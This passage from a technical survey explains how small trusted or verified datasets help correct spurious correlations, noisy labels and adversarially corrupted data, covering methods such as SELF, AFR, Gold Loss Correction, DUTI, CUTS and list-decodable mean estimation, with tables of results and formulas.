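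The paper states that the first 25% of the rare examples brought 67% of the total gain, averaged over the four datasets, but the results in its appendix average only 56% at that point and reach 67% when the set includes 37.5% of the rare examples. The share of the gain at 25% also varies widely, from 7% on Waterbirds, where the rare groups were already tiny, to 95% on CivilComments. A quarter of the rare examples can be nearly as good as all of them, but mainly where class imbalance was most of the problem.

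### Choosing which examples to label

Class balancing left CelebA 13 points behind group balancing, and it requires a class label for every held-out example. LaBonte and colleagues designed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) to improve on both. The version that did best overall works as follows:

1. Keep a copy of the network from early in standard training, as well as the finished network.
2. Run both on the held-out examples, which need no labels yet, and measure how much their predicted probabilities differ.
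3. Request class labels for the 20, 100 or 500 examples on which they differ most.
4. Fine-tune the finished network's final layer on those examples, drawing equally from each class.

The two copies usually rely on the spurious feature to different degrees. This has little effect on their predictions when the background and the bird indicate the same class, but it can change a prediction when they conflict. The copies should therefore disagree more on the rare groups, whichever copy relies more on the background. LaBonte and colleagues prove this for a simplified linear model.

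They compared this choice with two simpler ones. One was to take the examples on which the finished network's loss was highest, which requires labels for the whole held-out set. The other was to choose at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy and its standard deviation over three runs.

| Examples chosen by | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 93.0 ± 0.3% | 83.9 ± 0.9% | 79.1 ± 2.1% | 70.7 ± 2.5% |
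| Highest loss | 92.6 ± 0.8% | 83.0 ± 6.1% | 62.7 ± 4.6% | 72.2 ± 2.2% |
| Chance | 91.1 ± 1.9% | 80.2 ± 6.4% | 80.5 ± 1.6% | 65.0 ± 4.0% |

Choosing examples at random worked surprisingly well. It came within 4 points of choosing by disagreement on Waterbirds and CelebA and did slightly better on CivilComments, but was almost 6 points behind on MultiNLI. Its results varied much more on CelebA, where even 500 random photographs include only four or five blond men on average. Choosing by loss failed on CivilComments, apparently because it selected comments that were too difficult or mislabeled. After fine-tuning, the network still misclassified over 99% of the selected comments.

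LaBonte and colleagues say that SELF can use as few as 20 class labels, and less than 3% of the held-out labels. Twenty was the smallest size they tried, and they don't list the size they chose for each dataset. Larger sets tended to do better, except on MultiNLI. The 3% figure can't apply to Waterbirds alone, because 20 labels are already 3.3% of its 600 held-out images. It holds for the four datasets together, since 500 labels on each would be 2.7% of the total. A cautious reading is that SELF needs between 20 and 500 class labels per dataset.

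### Why retraining on unbalanced data seemed to help

LaBonte and colleagues improved worst-group accuracy without extra data or group labels, a result they called a "free lunch". They trained a network on 95% of the training set and retrained its final layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes both times. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments, compared with class-balanced training on the whole set. It wasn't clear why this should help, since the 5% had the same shortage of rare groups as the rest.

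Hill and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, first suspected neural collapse, a tendency for the features of all the training examples in a class to converge on the class average. Common groups would dominate that average, so a final layer fitted to it would classify examples from rare groups poorly. Held-out examples wouldn't have collapsed, so refitting the layer on them might give a fairer classifier. But Hill and colleagues found that the collapse was far from complete even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The hypothesis also required retraining to find the classifier that leaves the widest margin between the classes, but the retrained layer was still some way from that classifier after ten times the usual number of steps.

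They then varied the ratio of rare to common examples from 0.05 to 1, separately in the training set and the held-out set. Retraining helped substantially only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it hurt when the held-out set was worse balanced. Without class balancing at either stage, retraining on data with the usual proportions did not clearly beat standard training on any of the four benchmarks.

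Hill and colleagues therefore attribute most of the gain from retraining the final layer to a weak baseline. The earlier paper had balanced the classes during standard training by sampling rare classes more often, which can badly reduce worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments. Retraining the final layer recovered accuracy that a better balancing method would not have lost.

But group balance doesn't fully explain the results. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. On CelebA, only about 2% of the photographs that SELF chose by disagreement showed blond men, compared with 1% in the held-out set. SELF still did 10 points better than class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set. Choosing photographs at random, which doesn't favour blond men, did 6 points better than that retraining. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because LaBonte and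 colleagues selected SELF's settings by worst-group accuracy but used fixed settings for class-balanced retraining.

### Weights in place of group labels

Hill and colleagues' explanation also covers automatic feature reweighting (AFR), a 2023 method that retrains the final layer on held-out data with the same proportions as the training set. AFR gives each example the weight

$$\omega_i \propto \frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i},$$

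where $n_{y_i}$ is the number of held-out examples in its class, $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the original network gives to the correct class, and $\gamma$ is a setting to tune. The first factor balances the classes. The second gives more weight to examples that the network gets wrong, which tend to come from the rare groups.

Suppose the network typically gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for blond women and 0.4 for blond men. With $\gamma = 5.6$, each blond man counts $e^{5.6 \times 0.5} \approx 16$ times as much as a blond woman. CelebA has about 16 blond women for every blond man, so the two groups have nearly equal influence even without group labels. With $\gamma = 0$, AFR reduces to class-balanced retraining.

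Equal influence may still be too little when the held-out set is small. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out the best weight for a rare class when someone retrains a final layer with $d$ features on $n$ examples. Their theory covers classes, not groups, and assumes a squared-error loss and features that follow a normal distribution. If $\pi_+$ is the share of the rare class, $\pi_-$ that of the common one, and $\delta = d/n$, each rare example should count

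$$\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

times as much as a common one. The first term is the usual correction, which makes the total weights equal. The second grows as data become scarce. For a class that makes up 20% of the data, with five examples per feature, the usual weight is 4 but the best weight is 7.

The formula works only if $\delta < 2\pi_+$, which means that the number of rare examples, $n\pi_+$, must exceed half the number of features, $d/2$. Below that, no weight can make the two classes equally accurate, however many common examples there are. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so it would need more than 1,024 rare examples. But most features of a trained network vary very little or move together. In Stromberg and colleagues' experiments, three directions in feature space captured 99% of the variation on CelebA, and two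 were enough for a task of separating aeroplanes from trucks. Using those numbers as $d$, they found that the larger weight helped even with 20 retraining examples, only one or two of which were aeroplanes in the second task. This might explain why so few rare examples can correct a final layer, although directions with little variation might still matter for the rare group.

The theory also favours evening out the classes by weighting rather than by discarding examples from the larger classes, especially when data are limited. The evidence for groups is mixed. In LaBonte and colleagues' experiments, sampling the groups equally from all the held-out data beat discarding by about 2.5 points on CivilComments and MultiNLI, but was about a point worse on CelebA.

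### Group labels hidden in tuning

JTT, AFR and SELF fit their networks without group labels, but all three use them to choose settings. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, object that this limits the methods to cases where someone already knows the spurious feature and has labelled it. JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds also fell from 86.7% to 76.0% when it had only 5% of the validation set to tune on. Counting all the group labels that each method used on CelebA changes how many labels the methods appear to need.

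| Method | Group labels on CelebA | Worst group, CelebA | Worst group, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 182,637 | 88.9% | 91.4% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 19,867 | 88.3% | 92.9% |
| JTT | 19,867 | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| SELF | about 9,900 | 83.9% | 93.0% |
| SSA, 5% of validation set | 993 | 86.7% | 87.1% |
| JTT, 5% of validation set | 993 | 82.2% | 76.0% |
| Class-balanced retraining | 0 | 73.7% | 92.6% |

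With the same 993 labels, SSA did better than JTT on CelebA, and its advantage on Waterbirds was larger. Using group labels only for tuning seems wasteful if someone has to collect them anyway.

LaBonte and colleagues anticipated the objection and reduced SELF's tuning set to 1% of its labels, which left 6 images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA. SELF still performed well. But it is hard to measure worst-group accuracy on sets this small, because on average 99 CelebA photographs contain fewer than one blond man and six Waterbirds images fewer than one waterbird on land. The result suggests that most of the 27 combinations of settings they tried work about equally well, not that six labels are enough to choose among them. Six labels might not be enough on a new dataset, where nobody knows which settings are reasonable.

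Ghaznavi and colleagues tuned their method, EVaLS, without any group labels. EVaLS retrains the final layer on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples from each class. To choose its settings, it uses the original network's predictions to divide the validation data into two parts with different proportions of the rare groups, splits each part by class, and keeps the settings that do best on the worst of the resulting subsets. EVaLS reached 85.3% on CelebA and 88.4% on Waterbirds, close to the 84.6% and 89.4% of a version tuned with true group labels. But it relies on the predictions to separate the groups. They barely did so on CivilComments and MultiNLI, which Ghaznavi and colleagues treat as outside the method's scope.

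*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) also avoids tuning on group labels. The method blurs every training image and records whether the finished network changes its prediction. Predictions based on the background should survive blurring, but exceptions to that rule are memorised from finer details, which blurring removes. On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the images in the two rare groups, but only 7.3% and 3.5% in the two common ones. Retraining the network with more weight on the images whose prediction changed raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. These results come from a single run on one dataset, and Kumar did not test other amounts of blur.

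A signal like this could also reduce the number of images people have to check to find rare examples. Blurring flagged 462 images, about 39 of which were waterbirds on land. Finding that many at random would take over 3,300 checks. These images wouldn't be ideal for refitting a final layer, since the network has already trained on them, and it isn't clear that blurring would find rare examples as well in new images.

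Group labels can also lead a method to correct for the wrong spurious feature, or for only one of several. Ghaznavi and colleagues compared methods on UrbanCars, a set of car images with two spurious features, when only one of the features was labelled. Deep feature reweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.6% and Group DRO 73.1%, while SELF reached 83.2% and EVaLS 82.1%. They also tested an artificial dataset in which the unlabelled spurious feature was the colour of a digit or a piece of clothing. The more strongly colour predicted the class, the further deep feature reweighting fell behind EVaLS, because a set balanced for the labelled feature can still be badly unbalanced for the unlabelled one.

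## Correcting for wrong labels with a small clean sample

Balancing the groups in a trusted set helps when the labels in the untrusted data are mostly right. Suppose instead that 60% of the retailer's coats are labeled "dress". A network trained on the million pictures will call most coats dresses, and two hundred checked pictures are too few to teach it every kind of clothing from scratch. But they may be enough to show the pattern of labeling errors, which would make the million untrusted labels usable. Hendrycks and colleagues based a method called Gold Loss Correction on this idea.

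### The corruption matrix

The method describes the labeling errors with a corruption matrix, whose entry $C_{ij}=p(\tilde y=j\mid y=i)$ is the probability that an example with true class $i$ is labeled $j$.

1. Train a network on the untrusted labels as they are. For an input $x$, it outputs a probability $\hat p(\tilde y=j\mid x)$ for each label.
2. Run this network on the trusted examples. If $A_i$ is the set of trusted examples whose true class is $i$, average the outputs over that set:

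$$\hat C_{ij}=\frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{x\in A_i}\hat p(\tilde y=j\mid x).$$

3. Train a new network $g$, whose outputs are probabilities for the true class, to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{trusted}}\ell\big(g(x),y\big)+\sum_{\text{untrusted}}\ell\big(\hat C^{\mathsf T}g(x),\tilde y\big).$$

Multiplying by $\hat C^{\mathsf T}$ turns probabilities for the true class into probabilities for the label the example would carry. The new network can therefore fit the wrong labels while its own output still predicts the true class.

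Suppose the catalogue contains only coats and dresses, and 10% of the dresses carry the label "coat". Then

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.6\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The network from step 1 learns to give a coat a probability of about 0.4 for "coat", so it predicts "dress". On four trusted coats it might output 0.35, 0.45, 0.38 and 0.42, which average to the correct 0.40. In step 3, if $g$ gives a picture the probability $s$ of being a coat, the predicted probability of the label "coat" is $0.4s+0.1(1-s)=0.1+0.3s$. Since 40% of coats and 10% of dresses carry that label, the best fit is $s=1$ for coats and $s=0$ for dresses. The new network therefore separates the classes even though most of the coats' labels were wrong.

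The correction can still work when the estimate is quite rough. If the first entry were estimated as 0.5 instead of 0.4, the best fit for coats would be $s=0.75$, and the network would still call them coats. It would stop doing so only if the estimated entry exceeded 0.7. But no correction works if the two rows are the same, because the label then contains no information about the class.

Averaging the probabilities is also important. A simpler method counts the network's predicted classes on the trusted examples. In this example, the network would predict "dress" for every coat, so counting would give an estimate that 100% of coats carry that label. Hendrycks and colleagues found this bias in practice. With random label errors on CIFAR-10 and 5% trusted data, counting gave an average error rate of 22.4%, compared with 9.0% for averaging.

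### Why the number of classes sets the budget

One trusted coat provides an estimate of the whole coat row, because the network outputs a probability for every label. If the network had learned the label frequencies exactly, and they were the same for all coats, one coat would be enough. In practice the outputs vary, and if their standard deviation within class $i$ is $\sigma_i$, their average has a standard error of about $\sigma_i/\sqrt{|A_i|}$. With $\sigma_i=0.2$, 16 coats give a standard error of 0.05. The formula doesn't include the size of the untrusted set, though more untrusted data should make the network in step 1 more accurate.

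The method therefore needs some number $m$ of trusted examples in every class. If the expert can choose pictures from each of $K$ classes, the total is $mK$. If the expert checks pictures at random, they must check at least $m/\pi_{\min}$ on average, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest class. Sixteen pictures from each of ten classes would fit within the retailer's budget of two hundred. But if scarves make up 1% of the catalogue, two hundred random pictures would include about two scarves, and finding 16 would take about 1,600 checks.

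An experiment on CIFAR-100 suggests that $m$ can be small. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the matrix from 25 trusted images per class. When they replaced this estimate with the true matrix, the average error fell by only 0.96 points. The 2,500 images were therefore enough to estimate the matrix's 10,000 entries almost as well as the task required.

### What the correction gained

The table gives error rates averaged over eleven noise strengths, from no corruption to complete corruption. "Random" means the corrupted labels are chosen at random, and "consistent" means all the corrupted labels in a class change to the same other class.

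| Dataset | Trusted examples | Trusted data alone | Random, uncorrected | Random, corrected | Consistent, uncorrected | Consistent, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 (5%) | 39.6% | 31.9% | 9.0% | 53.3% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12,500 (25%) | 17.4% | 32.7% | 6.4% | 52.7% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 (5%) | 82.4% | 48.8% | 42.4% | 62.1% | 27.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12,500 (25%) | 52.2% | 45.4% | 27.3% | 59.6% | 24.7% |
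| IMDB film reviews | 1,250 (5%) | 36.9% | 26.7% | 25.0% | 49.2% | 25.2% |
| IMDB film reviews | 6,250 (25%) | 22.2% | 21.4% | 18.7% | 39.4% | 18.5% |

As with the MNIST digits, consistent errors do more harm than random ones if left uncorrected, but on the image datasets they are easier to correct. If every cat is labeled "dog" and every dog "horse", the labels are all wrong but still identify the class. At the highest noise strength, random labels carry no information about the class, so the network can learn only from the trusted examples.

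The untrusted data matter less as the trusted set grows. With 6,250 trusted film reviews, the correction was less than 4 points better than training on those reviews alone. Very small trusted sets gave mixed results on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The correction reduced the average error from 51.0% to 19.4% with consistent label mistakes and 0.1% trusted data, but raised it from 25.5% to 28.1% with random mistakes and 1% trusted data.

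On CIFAR-10, trusted labels helped when the label errors were consistent but made almost no difference when they were random. Forward correction, an older method, estimates the matrix from the untrusted data alone, by assuming that the images a network most confidently assigns to a class really belong to it. With random label errors, it misclassified 9.1% of test images, about the same as Gold Loss Correction with 2,500 trusted images. With consistent errors, it misclassified 38.6%, compared with 6.6% for Gold Loss Correction. Adding the trusted images to forward correction's training data didn't help (47.8%), so the benefit came from using them to estimate the matrix.

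Estimating the matrix without trusted labels always requires an assumption. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), for example, assumes that each label is more common in its own class than in any other. This holds for the coats and dresses above, but not for a dataset in which most labels have been swapped.

Gains on real labeling errors are smaller. On Clothing1M, with all 50,000 human annotations, Gold Loss Correction reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for forward correction.

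### When errors depend on the input

Applying one matrix to every example assumes that the errors depend only on the true class. Suppose instead that 60% of coats are long, and the retailer's program labels every long coat "dress" and every other coat correctly. The trusted coats still average to 0.4 and 0.6, so the matrix is the same as before. But long coats are now never labeled "coat", so the best fit for them is $s=0$, and the corrected network still classifies them as dresses. More trusted coats would make the estimated average more precise but wouldn't fix this. Training directly on the trusted coats, which the method also does, can help somewhat.

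*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that methods for estimating a corruption matrix without trusted labels did much worse when the errors depended on the image than when they were random. Even with random errors, one such method's estimates got much worse once more than half of the labels were wrong.

### Finding the individual errors

Trusted examples can also help to locate particular wrong labels, which doesn't require the errors to depend only on the class. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, looked for the smallest set of label changes that would make a model agree with the trusted examples. If $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels, and $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ the trusted ones, the problem is

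$$\min_{Y'}\ \text{distance}(Y',Y)\quad\text{such that a model trained on }(X,Y')\text{ predicts }\tilde Y\text{ on }\tilde X\text{ and }Y'\text{ on }X.$$

Their algorithm, DUTI, solves an approximate version in which labels can change by degrees and each change carries a penalty. It repeatedly halves the penalty until it has flagged more labels than an expert is willing to check.

They tested it on three datasets with simulated errors.

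| Task | Training examples | Wrong labels | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan decisions | 340 | 96 | 40 |
| Income above $50,000 | 1,000 | 218 | 40 |
| Handwritten digits | 400 | 133 | 160 |

DUTI found the errors more accurately than the rival methods on all three. How much work it saves is less clear. On the digits, it suggested the right replacement for more than half of the wrong labels within 200 flagged images. An expert who checked 200 of the 400 images at random would also find about half of the errors, and wouldn't need 160 trusted digits first.

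The choice of trusted examples matters as much as their number. In an artificial hiring dataset, past decisions discriminated against well-educated applicants from one background. DUTI found many of the biased labels using two trusted cases, but it would have found none if the biased and fair rules had agreed on both cases. DUTI has to retrain the model at every step, which in 2018 limited it to a few thousand training examples and to models much simpler than neural networks.

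### Weighing whole sources

If the retailer's pictures come from sixty marketplaces, it may be enough to work out which marketplaces to trust. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compared each source with a small trusted reference set. For source $i$ they estimated the discrepancy

$$d_i=\max_h\left|\hat\epsilon_i(h)-\hat\epsilon_T(h)\right|,$$

where $\hat\epsilon_i(h)$ and $\hat\epsilon_T(h)$ are the losses of a predictor $h$ on the source and on the reference set. The discrepancy is large if some predictor does well on one and badly on the other. They then chose weights $\alpha_i\ge 0$ that add up to 1 and minimise

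$$\sum_i\alpha_i d_i+\lambda\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i}},$$

where $m_i$ is the number of examples from source $i$. The first term favours sources that resemble the reference set, and the second favours spreading the weight over many examples. The reference set counts as one of the sources, so the method can fall back on it if everything else is bad.

In one set of experiments, Konstantinov and Lampert used a reference set of 500 animal photographs and 59 other sources of the same size. They corrupted up to all 59 sources in six ways, such as shuffling labels or blurring images, and tested their method on 85 classification tasks. With 50 sources corrupted, the method clearly beat training on the reference set alone in 442 of 510 cases and was never clearly worse. With all 59 corrupted, it matched training on the reference set alone. Methods that take a median across sources did badly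 once more than half were corrupted, because the median became unreliable. A reference set makes it possible to recognise a minority of good sources, at least when the bad data come in separate batches.

The gain was modest when the differences between sources were real. With 100 reference reviews of one Amazon product and 100 reviews of each of 956 other products, training on the weighted data gave an error rate of 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for the reference reviews alone and 31.2% for all the data without weighting.

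These reference sets were small partly because the predictors were linear and had at most 100 features. A large neural network could fit almost any labels in both datasets, so the discrepancy would be near its maximum for every source and would be a poor measure of a source's quality.

### Correcting a model after training

Unlike these methods, which train a new model, corrective unlearning changes a finished one to remove the effect of bad training data, usually after someone has identified some of the bad examples. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (de Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) compared five such methods. On Food-101N, a set of 310,000 food photographs with about 20% wrong labels, the best method gave the wrongly labelled images random labels and briefly fine-tuned the network on the whole set. This raised accuracy from 71.3% to 73.1% in 41 minutes. Retraining without the wrong labels reached 74.2%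 but took 422 minutes.

These methods reduce computation but not the work of checking labels. They require a list of the wrong labels and treat every other example as clean, which can mean trusting tens of thousands of examples. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods degrade rapidly when the list contains less than 80% of the bad examples. de Santana and Cordeiro found substantial gains from less complete lists, but they tested this only with random label errors, which may be easier to correct than deliberate manipulation.

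They also report that removing bad examples can hurt when the images belong to none of the classes. The numbers are hard to interpret because two networks retrained on the same number of clean CIFAR-10 images, about 20,000, reached 91.0% accuracy in one test and 75.6% in another.

### Guessing which examples to trust

Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025), in *SAP*, avoided checking labels. They took the 1,000 training images with the lowest loss, assuming that these probably had correct labels. For each layer of the network, SAP finds the directions in which the layer's inputs vary across those images. It then shrinks the weights along directions in which the inputs hardly vary, because those weights may be left over from memorising wrong labels. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 with 25% random errors. SCRUB is a rival unlearning method.

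| Method | Known correct labels | Known wrong labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0 | 79.5% |
| SCRUB | 1,000 | 200 | 83.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 5,000 | 0 | 85.2% |
| SCRUB | 5,000 | 1,000 | 85.3% |
| SAP | 0 | 0 | 85.5% |
| Retraining on all correct labels | about 35,600 | about 11,900 | 92.5% |

Even the validation labels used for tuning had the same errors, so SAP needed no verified labels. But it closed less than half of the gap to full retraining, and only about a quarter on CIFAR-100. Using more than 1,000 images brought no significant gain.

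Low-loss examples are not a reliable substitute for verified ones. When Kodge and colleagues fine-tuned on them, accuracy on new images fell drastically. The network already classifies these examples with confidence, so they contain little that would correct it. Low loss can also pick out the wrong labels. In the coat example, the first network gives a coat a probability of 0.6 for "dress" and 0.4 for "coat". The loss is therefore about 0.51 for a coat wrongly labelled "dress" and 0.92 for a correctly labelled one, so selecting by loss would favour the errors. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) runs the same risk, because it automatically selects a subset it presumes is clean, trains a model on it, and uses that model to estimate the corruption matrix. Selecting examples without checking their labels is reasonable when most labels in every class are right, but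 someone has to check a few labels to know whether they are.

### Subtracting the corruption

The method in *Subtract the Corruption*, called CUTS, uses deliberately corrupted examples. It fine-tunes the faulty model, with weights $\theta_{\text{mix}}$, on a small set of images with wrong labels until it reaches new weights $\theta_{\text{proxy}}$. The difference $\tau=\theta_{\text{proxy}}-\theta_{\text{mix}}$ is roughly the direction in which wrong labels push the weights, so CUTS moves the model the other way:

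$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{mix}}-\alpha\tau.$$

To choose $\alpha$ without clean labels, CUTS looks for the value at which images with similar features most often receive the same prediction.

With 60% random errors on CIFAR-10, CUTS raised the accuracy of a pretrained image model from 51.9% to 91.8% using 1,000 images with random labels. Fine-tuning on the same images with correct labels gave 94.2%, and training without any wrong labels gave 98.4%. SAP reached 72.0% with the correctly labelled images, perhaps because they weren't chosen for low loss. Increasing the set from 2% to 10% of the training data made little difference to CUTS. Pretraining mattered much more. For a network trained from random weights with 40% random errors, CUTS raised accuracy from 60.0% to 65.8%, and fine-tuning on correct labels reached 69.2%.

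CUTS needs no verified labels when the errors are random, because anyone can assign random labels to pictures. For other errors, the user must know what kind to correct. If coats are often labelled "dress", the corrupted set has to consist of coats labelled "dress", so someone must first identify the coats. On Clothing1M, where the true pattern of errors was unknown, using 1,000 randomly labelled images raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of correctly labelled images raised it to 71.6%.

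## When most of the data may be adversarial: what theory guarantees

A small clean sample can be used to correct wrong labels when the errors follow a pattern that the sample can reveal. An adversary who controls most of the data has no reason to create such a pattern. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant therefore made assumptions only about the good data. In their semi-verified model, a learner receives $n$ points, of which a fraction $\alpha$ are genuine, meaning independent draws from the distribution of interest, but the learner doesn't know which ones. The other $(1-\alpha)n$ points can be anything, including points an adversary chose after seeing the genuine ones. The learner also receives $k$ verified points from the genuine distribution, with $k$ much smaller than $n$.

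Most of the theory concerns a simple task, estimating the mean of the genuine distribution. For the retailer, each point could be the list of features $\phi(x)$ of a picture labelled "coat". The genuine points come from pictures that really show coats, and the goal is to estimate the average features of such pictures.

### Why some points must be verified

Suppose half of the points are genuine, and the adversary makes the other half by drawing from the same distribution and shifting every point the same long distance in one direction. The dataset then consists of two clusters with the same size and shape, and no algorithm can do better than guess which one is genuine, however large $n$ is. A single verified point is enough to identify the genuine cluster, because the point falls inside it. If only a quarter of the points are genuine, the adversary can make three shifted clusters instead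 of one.

This symmetry can't arise when the genuine points are a clear majority. For $\alpha \ge 0.51$, Charikar and colleagues can estimate the mean without any verified points, with error of order $\sigma$, where $\sigma$ bounds the standard deviation of the genuine data in every direction.

### A short list of candidates

An algorithm that can't determine which of two clusters is genuine can still output the mean of each. In list-decodable learning, an idea from 2008, the algorithm outputs $m$ candidate answers, at least one of which must be accurate. Charikar and colleagues showed that this problem and the semi-verified one can each be converted into the other.

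Choosing a single answer from a list of $m$ candidates takes about $\log m$ verified points. When we compare the accurate candidate with a clearly wrong one on $k$ verified points, the chance of picking the wrong one shrinks roughly as $e^{-ck}$ for some constant $c$. The chance that any of the wrong candidates beats the accurate one is then at most $m e^{-ck}$, which is small once $k$ is somewhat larger than $(\log m)/c$. Choosing among a thousand candidates therefore takes only about three times as many verified points as choosing among ten.

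In the other direction, suppose an algorithm needs $k$ verified points and we have none. We can draw $k$ points at random from the untrusted data and treat them as verified. They are all genuine with probability $\alpha^k$, so after about $(1/\alpha)^k$ such draws, at least one draw probably contained only genuine points. The algorithm's answers from all the draws form the list, which has 64 candidates when $\alpha = 1/4$ and $k = 3$. This conversion also limits how small $k$ can be. If every adequate list has at least $m$ candidates, then $k$ must be at least about $\log m/\log(1/\alpha)$.

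A short list is possible because bad points that resemble the genuine ones move the estimate only slightly, and those that pull it far away end up in a cluster of their own. The algorithm of Charikar and colleagues gives every point its own estimate of the mean, with a penalty that keeps the estimates close together. For each point, it then checks whether an average of the estimates belonging to at least $\alpha n/2$ points fits nearly as well as the point's own estimate. Genuine points tend to pass, since there are $\alpha n$ of them, while isolated points fail and lose weight. An adversary can get bad points through by grouping them, but the dataset has room for only about $1/\alpha$ groups as large as the genuine one.

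With at least $d/\alpha$ untrusted points in $d$ dimensions, the result is a list of about $1/\alpha$ candidates, one of which lies within

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}$$

of the true mean, leaving out a constant factor. Apart from the logarithm, the error is of order $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, and choosing from the list takes about $\log(1/\alpha)$ verified points. Neither number depends on $d$. If $d$ is 10,000 and a quarter of the points are genuine, the formula gives an error of about $2.9\sigma$, whereas a typical genuine point is $100\sigma$ from the mean.

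More verified points don't reduce this error, because they only help select the best candidate already on the list. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, trace the problem to the clusters that earlier methods looked for, which might contain only a fraction $\alpha$ of the genuine points. If the standard deviation is $\sigma$, the average of that fraction can be as far as $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$ from the average of all the genuine points.

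### Buying accuracy with a longer list

An error of $2.9\sigma$ is large. Two Gaussian (normal) distributions whose means are that far apart overlap by only about 15%. Chen and colleagues therefore allowed the list to be longer and looked for a candidate within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth. They assumed that the genuine data are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and proved that a list of

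$$L=\exp\left(O\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right)$$

candidates is enough in any number of dimensions. They also showed that, in the worst case, no list can be much shorter.

The proof bounds the number of plausible means, where a mean is plausible if a fraction $\alpha$ of the dataset could have come from a Gaussian centred there. It assigns each point in space to the nearest plausible mean, which gives each mean its own region. If the means are far apart, at least half of each Gaussian lies in its own region. Each region then holds at least $\alpha/2$ of the dataset, so there are at most $2/\alpha$ plausible means. When the means are only $\varepsilon$ apart, the Gaussians overlap and much less of each one lies in its own region. The hard part of the proof is bounding that amount from below, which again limits the number of means because the regions together can't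 hold more than the whole dataset.

The trusted points then select a candidate through pairwise tests. For two candidates that are at least $4\varepsilon$ apart, project the trusted points onto the line between them and see on which side of the midpoint their average falls. The average of $k$ points has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{k}$ along that line, so a test that is accurate to within about $\varepsilon$ needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ points. An accurate candidate has to win up to $L$ tests, which adds a factor of $\log L$:

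$$k\approx\frac{\log L}{\varepsilon^2}\approx\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

Without the untrusted data, the natural estimate is the average of the trusted points. Its expected squared error is $d/k$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ trusted points. The table compares the methods for $\alpha = 1/4$, $\sigma = 1$ and $d = 10{,}000$, with constants dropped.

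| Method | Error | Trusted points | Untrusted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the trusted points | 2.9 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Short list (Charikar and colleagues) | 2.9 | 1 or 2 | 40,000 |
| Average of the trusted points | 0.5 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Long list (Chen and colleagues) | 0.5 | 31 | more than $10^{900}$ |

The long list needs fewer trusted points than the average does when $\log^2(1/\alpha)/\varepsilon^4 < d/\varepsilon^2$, which simplifies to

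$$\varepsilon>\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

In the example, the threshold is an error of 0.014. Trusted data alone are better for smaller errors, but even reaching the threshold would take about 52 million trusted points with either method. At a fixed error of 0.5, using untrusted data reduces the number of trusted points needed from about 8 dimensions upward.

These comparisons depend heavily on the dropped constants. The selection step in the proof returns a candidate within $8\varepsilon$ of the truth, so an error of 0.5 requires running the method with $\varepsilon = 0.5/8$. That multiplies the number of trusted points by $8^4 = 4{,}096$, from 31 to about 126,000, which is more than the 40,000 needed without any untrusted data. With this factor included, the method would need fewer trusted points than using trusted data alone only above about 31,000 dimensions, and the proof has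 other constants that it doesn't specify. The proof wasn't optimized for small constants, so a more careful analysis could well bring the number down. The theorem establishes that the number of trusted points needed stops growing with $d$, but 31 shouldn't be used as a practical sample size.

In theory, the number of trusted points can't fall much further. Combining the minimum list length with the conversion from trusted points to lists shows that at least about $\log(1/\alpha)/\varepsilon^2$ trusted points are needed when the number of dimensions is large enough. If $\varepsilon$ is a few hundredths, that means hundreds or thousands of trusted points, even with unlimited untrusted data.

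Finding the long list is also extremely expensive. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues needs

$$n\ge d^{\,C\log^2(1/\alpha)/\varepsilon^2}+\exp(L)$$

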